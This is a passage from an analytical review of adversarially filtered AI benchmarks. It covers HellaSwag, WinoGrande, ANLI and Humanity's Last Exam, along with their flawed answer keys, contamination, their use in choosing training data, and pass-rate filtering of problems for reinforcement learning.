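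| | OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 2025 | Few-shot | about 84 |
| | OLMo 2, 32 billion | 2025 | Not fine-tuned on the test | about 87 |
| | Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 2025 | Not fine-tuned on the test | about 84 or 92 |
| | People (five votes) | 2019 | | 95.6 |
| WinoGrande | RoBERTa | 2019 | Fine-tuned | 79.1 |
| | OLMo 2, 13 billion | 2025 | Few-shot | about 80 |
| | Gemma 3, 12 billion | 2025 | Not fine-tuned on the test | 58.9 |
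| | People (three votes) | 2019 | | 94.0 |
| ANLI round 3 | RoBERTa | 2019 | Fine-tuned | 44.4 |
| | XLNet | 2019 | Fine-tuned | 48.3 |
| | GPT-3 | 2020 | Few-shot | about 40 |

ALUM is a Microsoft model. Its score and GPT-4's come from the HellaSwag leaderboard, which Zellers and colleagues ran until they closed submissions in November 2024. The scores for the smaller OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, are calculated from forecast errors in *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025). The WinoGrande forecast missed by 10.01 points, or 12.47% of the true score, so the true score was about 80%. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 closed almost half the gap on ANLI between chance (33%) and the best fine-tuned model, which puts GPT-3 at about 40% if that model was XLNet.

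GPT-3 came within about six points of the best fine-tuned model on HellaSwag. The base version of GPT-4 then raised the top score from 85.6% to 95.3% with only ten examples in its prompt. The leaderboard allows a rough check on whether the HellaSwag training set mattered, because half of the test items come from categories that do not occur in it. The fine-tuned models BERT-Large and RoBERTa scored 4.7 and 4.2 points higher on the categories that do occur in it, while GPT-4 scored 0.9 points lower on them. GPT-4's score therefore doesn't seem to depend on anything it learned from the training set.

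On WinoGrande, OLMo 2 with a few examples in the prompt scored about the same as RoBERTa did after training on more than 40,000 similar problems. Both scored about 14 points below people. Google's Gemma 3, which is nearly the same size as this OLMo 2 model, scored 21 points lower in tests by Chizhov and colleagues. Because the two models are similar in size and age, much of that gap is more likely to come from how they were tested than from a difference in common sense.

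A model's HellaSwag score can depend heavily on the scoring method, as it does for Qwen 2.5. One common method counts the ending to which the model gives the highest average probability per token as its answer. The other shows the model all four endings and has it name one. Chizhov and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 scored about 84% with the first method and 92% with the second, while the larger OLMo 2 scored about 87% and 86%. The second method suits versions of a model that have learned to follow instructions, so a model's two scores may come from different versions. Either way, differences of a few points between scores from different reports mean little.

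ANLI was much harder for GPT-3 than the other two tests, and every smaller version of GPT-3 stayed at about 33%. OpenAI suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text. It scored 49.4%, about chance, on a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On RTE, an older NLI test not designed to fool models, it scored 69.0%, slightly below a fine-tuned BERT-Large at 71.7%. So some of ANLI's difficulty for GPT-3 probably came from NLI in general rather than from the adversarial writing.

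A year later, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google's FLAN, a model trained to follow instructions, beat few-shot GPT-3 on ANLI "by a large margin" without any examples in its prompt. The researchers had removed every NLI dataset from the training data of the version they tested. As with HellaSwag, much of the progress on ANLI needed no training on it or on similar tests. But ANLI has no human baseline like those for the other two tests, so no score obviously counts as passing it.

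Only large models have saturated HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues tested eight models with one to two billion parameters, and the best, SmolLM2, got about 70%. This helps explain why the test is still used. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) listed HellaSwag and WinoGrande among the benchmarks that appear in press releases for major models. *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (2026) still uses both and describes HellaSwag as a significant challenge for language models, which is true of the small models it studies but no longer of large ones.

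### Flawed questions and leaked text

In December 2022, Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a data-labelling company, published an audit of HellaSwag. Surge AI took 300 random items from the validation set and asked its raters whether another ending was at least as good as the official one, and whether they could rule out at least one wrong ending without reading the context. The raters flagged 107 items, or 36%, with a margin of error of about five points. In one item, about men playing lacrosse, the official ending contains the typo "ield", while a grammatical ending in which the men run around a field playing lacrosse counts as wrong. In another, on how to get good grades in economics, a wrong ending recommends reading any new textbook by Shakespeare.

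A model can lose a point for a sensible answer if a wrong ending is as good as the official one, but an absurd ending makes the question easier. The 36% figure therefore doesn't show whether HellaSwag makes models look better or worse than they are. It also comes from a company that sells human evaluation as an alternative to such benchmarks, although the examples it published are convincing.

Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini to label the 10,042 validation items. According to these labels, 85.1% of items have an implausible wrong ending, 8.0% have more than one correct ending, and 1.1% have a wrong official answer. By far the most common flaw, an implausible wrong ending, makes the test easier. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored 62% on all items and 64% on those with an implausible ending. These figures imply an accuracy of about 50% on the remaining 15% of items, though rounding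 makes this uncertain by several points.

The labels also allow a rough estimate of the highest score to expect. A model that always recognized the good endings would still lose about half of the 8.0% of questions where two endings are equally good, because it would have to guess, and all of the 1.1% where the official answer is wrong. It would score about 95%. GPT-4 got 95.3% and people got 95.6%. Near that level, most of the remaining errors probably reflect flaws in the answer key more than the model's ability. This estimate assumes that Gemini's labels are right and that the test set has the same flaws as the validation set.

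The same calculation gives about 92% for items from video captions and 96% for items from WikiHow. GPT-4 scored 90.1% on the captions but 98.0% on WikiHow, above both the estimate and the human score of 96.5%. One explanation is that a model can recognise the human-written ending even when two endings make equal sense.

Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the training data included material from the test. GPT-4 is less likely to have memorised the test set answers directly, because Zellers and colleagues kept them hidden. (Most developers report scores on the validation set, whose answers are public.) But the right endings for the WikiHow items come from articles that were already online, so the training data of a model trained on much of the web may include the originals. BERT-Large did worse on the WikiHow items (45.0%) than on the captions (51.7%), whereas RoBERTa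 did much better on the WikiHow items (90.9% against 74.6%). This pattern could also arise because the captions have more flawed labels and the longer WikiHow endings give a model more evidence. Testing models on how-to articles published after their training data were collected would help to separate these explanations.

Chizhov and colleagues argue that contamination is not the main reason models can answer without reading the context. When they removed the context, models often repeated their wrong answers as well as their right ones. Llama 3.2 was also no more likely to repeat its answer on items that closely resemble something in the HellaSwag training set. This is reasonable evidence about why the context matters so little, but it doesn't show how many points contamination adds to the scores. They concede that they can't rule out contamination for models whose training data are secret.

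Length is also a clue to the correct ending. The first few words of a text are generally harder to predict than later ones, so a longer ending tends to have a higher average probability per token. The human-written endings are often longer than the machine-written ones. Llama 3.2 got 72% of items right when the correct ending was the longest of the four and 59% when it was not. HellaSwag scores therefore partly reflect a side effect of the scoring method.

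The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits Chizhov and colleagues with GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag. In the latest version of their paper, however, they promote BenCheck, a package that runs their tests on any multiple-choice benchmark, and warn against relying on filtering. Removing the flawed items would remove most of the captions and leave a narrow set of tutorials, which would be a poor measure of a model's general abilities.

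WinoGrande did better on some of the same checks. With the question removed, Gemma 3 scored 49.8% on WinoGrande, which is chance, but still scored 64.6% on HellaSwag. This was expected because the two options in WinoGrande are just names or objects, which reveal nothing by themselves. Elazar and colleagues tested the dataset harder by leaving part of the sentence in place. BenCheck also flagged grammatical problems in 39% of WinoGrande's questions, which probably make it slightly harder for reasons unrelated to common sense.

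In another check, Chizhov and colleagues replaced the right answer with "none of the above". Gemma 3 chose this option on only 6% of the HellaSwag items and 5% of the WinoGrande items it had originally answered correctly. A model that could identify the other options as wrong should have chosen it far more often. The result suggests that the model picks the most plausible option regardless of whether it is possible, though models may also be biased against choosing "none of the above".

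### Training models to follow instructions

Researchers had used adversarially filtered data to prepare models for other tasks before large language models became common. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* compares GPT-3 on SuperGLUE with BERT++, a BERT-Large model fine-tuned on 392,000 examples from MultiNLI and 113,000 from the adversarially filtered SWAG before it was trained on SuperGLUE. The extra training improved BERT's score about as much as adding seven examples to a one-example prompt improved GPT-3's. But most of the extra training examples came from MultiNLI, so this comparison can't show what SWAG contributed.

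FLAN applied the idea on a much larger scale. Wei and colleagues took a language model with 137 billion parameters and trained it further on existing datasets rewritten as instructions, a method known as instruction tuning. It worked as follows:

1. They collected 62 public datasets and grouped them into twelve clusters by type of task, such as NLI, commonsense reasoning and translation.
2. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that express the task in plain language. An NLI template, for instance, asks whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.
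3. They took at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and mixed them together, with larger datasets getting more weight up to a limit of 3,000 examples.
4. They trained the model for 30,000 steps on batches of 8,192 tokens.
5. To test a type of task, they trained a separate copy of the model on all the other clusters, so that it had never been tuned on that type.

ANLI, HellaSwag and WinoGrande were all in this collection. Each served as a test when its cluster was held out and as training data when another cluster was. Because weights were capped, all datasets with more than 3,000 examples had the same weight. If all 62 had reached the cap, each would have supplied about 1.6% of the examples. The actual share was probably a little higher, since each copy left out at least one cluster and some datasets may have been too small to reach the cap. ANLI's share could be up to three times as large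 if its rounds counted separately.

Much of this material had also not been selected by the adversarial methods. Most of ANLI's training examples are failed attempts to fool the model, so if Wei and colleagues sampled ANLI at random, only around one in seven of the examples they used had fooled it. AFLite had rejected more than three quarters of the problems in WinoGrande's full training set. Only HellaSwag's examples had all passed adversarial filtering. The failed attempts could still have been useful, as they seem to have been in the randomized study of question answering.

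Wei and colleagues ran three ablations, experiments that remove or vary one part of a method to see what it contributes. None isolates the adversarial datasets:

- They varied the number of training clusters from one to seven and tested on NLI, commonsense reasoning and questions about facts. Scores rose as they added clusters, except when they added sentiment analysis. They note that this can't show which cluster helped most. ANLI and HellaSwag were on the test side throughout, so the experiment gives no information about their value as training data.
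- They varied the size of the model. Instruction tuning substantially improved models with roughly 100 billion parameters on new types of task, but it made models with 8 billion or fewer worse.
- They removed the instructions and kept the examples. The model did substantially worse on new types of task, so the examples alone did not produce FLAN's gains.

A further reason for doubt is that FLAN beat the original model on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and of what a word refers to. Wei and colleagues think instructions add little here because the tests involve completing a sentence, which the model already learned to do in pretraining.

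FLAN shows that training on a varied collection of tasks can improve a large model on tasks it hasn't seen. The three datasets were a small part of that collection, and the evidence shows only that they were included. To measure ANLI's contribution, researchers could replace it with the same number of MultiNLI examples, train again, and compare the two models on tasks outside NLI. FLAN's ANLI result is clearer evidence of the reverse effect, that other kinds of training data can raise scores on an adversarial test.

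### Choosing pretraining data

Developers also use these tests to choose pretraining text. Pretraining a large model on every candidate mixture would be too expensive, so they train small models on each mixture and compare the models' benchmark scores. A benchmark can therefore influence a model even if no one trains on it.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how often small experiments pick the right mixture of training data. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, including versions of FineWeb, Dolma, C4 and DCLM, the corpus from the DataComp-LM project. The models had 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and they did three training runs for each collection at each size. The main score was an average over ten multiple-choice tests, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande each counted for a tenth of it.

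The researchers measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs of collections that the small models ranked in the same order as the models with 1 billion parameters did. The 25 collections make 300 possible pairs, and guessing would be right half the time. When collections were ranked by their average score on the ten tests, models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairs right.

Small models gave reliable rankings on ARC, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with far less compute than on HellaSwag. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, small models at first gave no useful information about the ranking, and decision accuracy rose only after they had used a certain amount of compute.

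Heineman and colleagues, who used the same collections, looked at why some tests give better guidance than others. They define a test's signal as the difference between the best and worst model's scores, divided by the mean score. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last few checkpoints of its training, also divided by the mean. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved at intervals. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79. Their results for the two adversarially filtered tests were:

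| | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy, by share of right answers (%) | 74.3 | 49.7 |
| Decision accuracy, by bits per byte (%) | 95.3 | 75.0 |
| Error in forecasting a 13-billion model's score (points) | 0.31 | 10.01 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio at 1.5 billion parameters | 39.8 | 14.1 |
| At 7 billion | 23.9 | 7.4 |
| At 13 billion | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| At 32 billion | 8.2 | 6.6 |

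When small models were scored by accuracy, the usual measure, WinoGrande was no better than chance for choosing between two collections of text, so including it in an average of ten tests mostly adds noise for models of that size. HellaSwag was more useful but still wrong for about a quarter of the pairs. Its scores hardly vary from one checkpoint to the next, but they also differed very little across the 25 collections.

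HellaSwag's signal-to-noise ratios are more favourable. At 1.5 billion parameters it had the highest ratio of any test Heineman and colleagues tried. By 32 billion, its ratio had fallen by nearly four fifths, because the gap between the best and worst models had shrunk from 18.0% of the mean score to 2.8% while the noise hardly changed. This is saturation, although HellaSwag still had the sixth-highest ratio among the individual tests. Heineman and colleagues had no large models trained on different mixtures of text, so they used open models by many developers that had used similar amounts of compute. The ratios therefore show how well HellaSwag separates one developer's model from another's, which is easier than separating models trained on similar mixtures.

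Bits per byte gave much better rankings than the share of right answers. It measures how improbable the right answer is under the model, so lower is better, and it changes smoothly even when a small model still gets nearly every question wrong. On HellaSwag it raised decision accuracy from 74.3% to 95.3%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because Heineman and colleagues also ranked the larger models by bits per byte, while developers usually want to know which model will give more right answers. Magnusson and colleagues kept the share of right answers as the target and used probabilities only to judge the small models. They still correctly predicted more than 80% of pairs on HellaSwag with 0.01% of the compute needed to train the larger models.

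These probability measures largely ignore the adversarial part of HellaSwag, which is telling the right ending from the wrong ones. The two that worked best for small models were the probability of the right answer, which leaves out the wrong endings, and the total probability of all the answers, which treats right and wrong endings alike. Measures that reward a model for preferring the right ending, as an ordinary HellaSwag score does, were no better for most small models and overtook the other two only close to the full amount of compute. In small experiments, then, HellaSwag seems to work mainly as a sample of captions and how-to articles for the model to predict. Unfiltered text from the same sources might do just as well, although nobody in these studies tested it.

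A test can also rank models consistently without measuring what it is meant to measure. Chizhov and colleagues worry that developers who choose training data by such scores may miss better options. Surge AI reports a more serious case, in which an unnamed researcher told the company that human ratings on real tasks had contradicted the benchmarks on half of his team's decisions about which model to launch. The team had relied on academic benchmarks such as BIG-Bench, so the account isn't evidence about HellaSwag in particular.

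It is harder to establish whether choosing data by these tests has produced more capable models. Developers typically train one large model on the winning mixture and report that it does well, without training large models on the mixtures they rejected. Magnusson and colleagues point out that the DataComp-LM project, which relied heavily on small experiments, did not compare several mixtures at its largest scale. Their own study does, but only up to 1 billion parameters, and it evaluates the larger models with the same ten tests it uses to rank the small ones. It shows that a small model's HellaSwag score can predict a larger model's, but not that the mixture with the best HellaSwag score makes a better model in other respects.

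The evidence is therefore stronger than for instruction tuning, because HellaSwag has been shown to help predict which mixture will score higher later, but it doesn't show a gain in general capability. Magnusson and colleagues are releasing all of their models, so other researchers could test for such a gain with little compute. They could choose the best mixture with and without HellaSwag and WinoGrande in the average, then compare the resulting larger models on tests not used in the choice.

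## Selecting frontier tests and training problems by what models get wrong (2024–2026)

By 2024, the best models scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, so test makers went back to collecting questions that current models get wrong, ideally ones that no current model can answer. Meanwhile, developers who train models by reinforcement learning began choosing practice problems by how often a model solves them, preferring those it solves some of the time.

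### How Humanity's Last Exam screened its questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 2,500 questions organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The organisers intended it to be the last broad, closed-ended academic test that models would need. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions on subjects from quantum mechanics to classical ballet. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

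A question had to pass several checks:

1. The contributor wrote the question, its answer and a detailed solution. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, and the rest require an exact short answer.
2. Software put the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If it had no image, o1-mini and o1-preview tried it too. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the contributor's answer.
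3. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.
4. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field suggested improvements, and the organisers and expert reviewers then chose the final questions.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 questions passed the model screen. Without the allowance for lucky guesses, the screen would have rejected most multiple-choice questions that were far too hard for the models. If six models guess blindly among five options, there is a 66% chance that at most one is right, but only a 26% chance that all six are wrong.

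After the release, the organisers used models as a filter again. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with a search tool. Removing those that were easy to look up hardly changed scores.

Phan and colleagues cite Adversarial NLI and Dynabench among the earlier projects that filtered questions in several stages, but HLE differs from both in having a panel of models from several companies and no retraining between rounds. The panel was meant to make the test hard for models in general. The early scores, in per cent, suggest that it did:

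| Model | On the screening panel | All questions | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | – | 8.5 |
| o3-mini | No | – | 13.4 |

Grok 2 was not used in the screening but scored about as low as the models that were. The screening models scored above zero because a model's answers vary between attempts and because some multiple-choice guesses are correct. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would score up to about 4.8%, more than GPT-4o scored. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

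On text-only questions, o3-mini scored 5.6 points higher than o1. However, o1 was one of the models used to select the questions and o3-mini was not, so some of the gap may come from adversarial selection, which lowers the scores of the models used for it. In mathematics, o3-mini scored 18.6% and o1 scored 7.4%, but in the humanities o1 led by 8.8% to 5.2%.

### From 8% to 61%

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would score above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. Progress was a little slower. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3%, followed by GPT-5 with 25.3% and Grok 4 with 24.5% (University of Sydney, 2026). By September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 61.4% in its strongest setting, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 59.1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*.

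Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that leaderboards often mix scores on the full test with scores on the text-only part, and that many leave out models that can use tools. Mixing the scores matters little for long-run comparisons, because the two differ by at most 0.4 points in the early table and scores have since risen by more than 50 points. Tools could matter more, because HLE's makers designed the questions to resist a quick search, and scores from models with a search engine and a calculator are not directly comparable to scores from models without them.

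Because the 2,500 questions are public, developers can also tune models to them or train on them by accident. The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect this, and they collected a second private set from late contributors. A large gap between public and private scores would show that models had learned the public questions rather than the subjects.

HLE stopped being one of the hardest tests in less than two years. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original HLE under "legacy evaluations", and the company's main index uses a set called HLE-Diamond instead. Phan and colleagues had planned for this with HLE-Rolling, a version they would update with corrections and new questions so that researchers could switch to it once models neared the ceiling of the original.

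### Wrong answers among the questions that no model could answer

Selecting questions that models fail also lets in questions with wrong answer keys, and HLE was particularly exposed to this. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models never agreed with it, all 2,100 would have passed the screen and made up 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The reviewers were unlikely to catch them all, since the organisers did not expect them to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

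The organisers paid a bounty for reports of errors after the release and recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of the questions. They also ran two audits in which experts checked 200 questions each and the original authors could reply. After the first audit, they removed or revised questions with similar faults. From the second, they estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers.

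In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit concluding that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues responded by reviewing questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which they say is close to FutureHouse's method. In several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the answer and others did not. Some questions draw on contributors' own unpublished experiments, and some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option rather than one that is certainly right.

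These are good reasons not to treat every disagreement as an error, but they are hard to reconcile with the description of HLE's answers as unambiguous and easy to verify. If a reviewer has to find an obscure paper or trust an unpublished experiment, a model can lose marks for a reasonable answer, and nobody outside the project can easily tell.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, went further and released a corrected version of HLE. Outside experts checked each question, answer and solution, several models each tried the question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. Of HLE's questions, 668 passed this review unchanged. Two teams of experts independently repaired the questions that seemed fixable, and the final version includes 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689, more than a quarter of HLE, are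 marked as uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the necessary expertise.

It would be wrong to conclude that only 668 questions were sound. Many of the repairs affect only the written solution, which plays no part in scoring. To measure the effect on scores, Zhai and colleagues looked separately at questions where they had changed the question or the answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the text-only questions, averaged over five runs:

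| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
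| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

For five of the seven models, the gain on the whole test is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, so the changed questions must make up about a quarter of the text-only test. This is well above the organisers' figure of 15.4%.

The same arithmetic gives a rough accuracy on the questions that Zhai and colleagues left unchanged. GPT-5.2 got about 40% of these right, compared with 52.5% of the corrected ones, and Grok got about 24%, compared with 43.1%. All seven models did better on the corrected questions. This would be expected if an easy question could get into HLE only with a wrong answer key, because with the right key, one of the panel's models would have answered it correctly and the screen would have rejected it.

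There are two other possible explanations. The questions that Zhai and colleagues left unchanged include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong answer keys. They also used models' answers as evidence when making repairs, so the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give. However, their own company's model did not gain more than the others.

One of their corrections is debatable. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a small model draft text and a larger one accept or reject each token. The question was what share of tokens to expect the larger model to accept if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than all, because graphics cards carry out the two computations differently, so the results differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly all, arguing that the original confused an algorithm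 with its implementation. The correction makes the question clearer but also much easier, and an engineer who had run the check could reasonably prefer the original answer.

The corrections raised every score by 8 to 12 points but did not change the order of the models, except to separate two that had tied. The errors therefore mattered much less for comparing models than for judging how far they were from expert level. A flawless model would lose most of the marks on the changed questions and would probably score around 80% to 85% on the original test, or less if many of the uncertain questions also have wrong answer keys. This makes Claude Opus 5.5's 61.4% closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

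### Milder screens

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The researchers describe it as adversarially collected against GPT-4, but the screen was much milder than HLE's. Question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models, usually different releases of GPT-4, and could keep a question if at least one answer was wrong. Towards the end of the project, the researchers replaced one of the four models with the weaker GPT-3.5 so that the test would also be useful for small models.

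Requiring at least one wrong answer is a much weaker filter than requiring every answer to be wrong. If each model on a panel independently had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the question would pass SimpleQA's "at least one wrong" screen 94% of the time, but would pass HLE's "all wrong" screen of six models for exact-answer questions less than 2% of the time. SimpleQA's rule mostly removes questions that models answer reliably, and GPT-4o still got 38.2% of the final questions right, while o1-preview got 42.7%.

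Wei and colleagues put more effort into checking answers. A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed only if the two answers matched and their sources included at least two different websites. A third person then answered 1,000 of the 4,326 questions. After excluding grading errors and the third person's own mistakes, Wei and colleagues found problems with 2.8% of these questions, and they estimate an error rate of about 3% for the full dataset. One question failed because sources disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the naval reserve, and another because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was at the same exhibition in two different years. HLE's error rate is at least five times as high, although its questions are much harder to check.

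Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's models to see whether SimpleQA was hard only for OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, less than GPT-4o, which they took as a sign that the test is hard for leading models in general. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, and GPT-4o only 1%. Of the questions each attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38.0%. Claude may have skipped the questions it found hardest, so the comparison neither proves nor rules out that the screen put GPT-4o at a disadvantage.

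*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* used two reference models, both versions of Google's Gemini, to adjust whole tasks. In one task, a model must work out whether a logical expression such as "(not True) or False" is true. Making the expressions longer did not make the task harder, because the reference model evaluated them with a line of Python code. The researchers therefore replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with sentences the code could not evaluate, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". Making a task harder in this way does not fill the answer key with errors, because whoever builds the expression knows whether each part is true.

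The paper acknowledges that the choice of reference model shapes the test. If the model hadn't used Python, the researchers might have stopped at longer expressions, which would have been easy for any model that used it. The paper also says that a fair comparison of the reference models with others may not be possible, but that newer versions of the reference models should resolve this. That may be optimistic, since the penalty in *M-GATE* extended to other models in the same family.

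Its low headline scores also depend on how it averages the 23 tasks. It adds one percentage point to each accuracy and takes the harmonic mean, which falls sharply if a model fails at any task. Accuracies of 80% and 0% on two tasks have an ordinary average of 40% but a harmonic mean of about 2%. The best general-purpose model scored 9.8% by this measure and 23.9% by the ordinary average, and the best reasoning model scored 44.8% and 54.2%. Some of the lowest accuracies reflect output limits as well as reasoning, because the models ran out of space before answering.

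### Easy questions that models still get wrong

As models improved on expert questions, Google DeepMind built a test from prompts that are simple for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such prompts, chosen partly for "shock value", meaning that it is surprising when a leading model fails. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. HellaSwag similarly aimed to find questions that are trivial for people but not for models.

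Unlike the first models tested on HellaSwag, the best models now get almost all of these questions right, with the top five succeeding on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Kelly and colleagues group the prompts in families of four and also report how often a model succeeds four times out of four within a family, which averages 85.8% for the same five models. Most of this drop is expected, because four independent attempts with a 96% to 98% chance each would all succeed 85% to 92% of the time, but the paper presents it as a hidden lack of reliability. The stricter score is still useful, since someone who relies on a model for a long series of simple steps needs all of them to be right. Of the remaining wrong answers, 73% involve visual perception.

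Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, in a three-week competition ending on 15 December 2026. Dynabench asked people for much the same thing in 2020. According to Google's announcement, models made significant progress on the test in the previous six months, which is presumably why it needs new questions.

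### Why reinforcement learning favours problems of middling pass rate

Choosing problems for training is a different matter, because a problem that the model always fails can be as useless as one that it always solves. In a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model makes k attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. Attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then compares each reward with the group's average, r̄:

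change in the model's weights ∝ Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(attempt i)

Here π is the probability the model gives to an attempt, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. Attempts that do better than average become more likely, and the others less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and every attempt counts for zero, so the model learns nothing from the eight solutions the computer generated and checked.

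If p is the problem's pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, and the attempts are independent, then all k agree with probability p^k + (1 − p)^k. For k = 8, in per cent:

| Pass rate | All eight wrong | All eight right | Attempts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.3 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 10 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| 25 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 99.2 |
| 75 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 90.0 |
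| 95 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 33.7 |
| 99 | 0.0 | 92.3 | 7.7 |

The screen for exact-answer questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) keeps those that every model gets wrong, while SimpleQA's screen drops those that every model gets right. For training that rewards correct answers, a developer wants problems the model solves some of the time. Most of HLE's exact-answer questions would have been useless for training a model as strong as those on the 2025 panel in this way, because it would rarely have solved one.

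Even when the attempts disagree, lopsided groups usually carry less information. For k attempts with pass rate p, the average squared difference from the group's mean is p(1 − p)(k − 1)/k. With eight attempts, this is 0.219 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.042 at 95%, about a fifth as much. Some versions of the method divide each difference by the group's standard deviation, which makes up for part of this. A single success among eight attempts then has a value of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each success in an even split. Dividing doesn't help when all the attempts succeed or all fail.

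Making more attempts per problem also helps. With 64 attempts at a problem with a 95% pass rate, all the attempts get the same result less than 4% of the time. A model can therefore still learn from hard and easy problems, but it needs many more attempts. A pass-rate filter mainly saves compute. If half the problems in a collection have a pass rate of 95% and half have 50%, then with eight attempts each, the model learns nothing from about a third of the groups of attempts. Dropping the easy half reduces that to under 1%.

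### What pass rates miss

Some problems with an ideal pass rate are bad for training, because the pass rate doesn't show why a model succeeds. For example, a model that guesses on a true-or-false question will be right about 50% of the time. Its attempts will nearly always include both right and wrong answers, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning happened to come before the lucky guesses. Questions that require an exact answer, rather than a choice between two, mostly avoid this.

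Keeping only problems with low pass rates also selects problems with wrong answer keys, as happened with HLE. If a model usually solves such a problem correctly, its pass rate is near zero, so the problem looks hard. If the wrong key matches a common mistake, the model will sometimes make that mistake and be rewarded for it. The order of models on HLE held up despite its errors, but these problems do more harm in training than in a test because the model learns the mistake.

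Setting a minimum pass rate removes many problems with wrong answer keys, but it also removes some good problems by chance. A developer who drops every problem with no successes in eight attempts would discard about 43% of the problems with a true pass rate of 10%, although more attempts would have produced correct answers to learn from.

Pass rates also change during training. A model may solve a problem half the time at first and 95% of the time later, so a filter applied only at the start will by then be keeping the wrong problems. Remeasuring pass rates during training is like updating the adversary between rounds, as Wallace and colleagues did in their twenty-round experiment.

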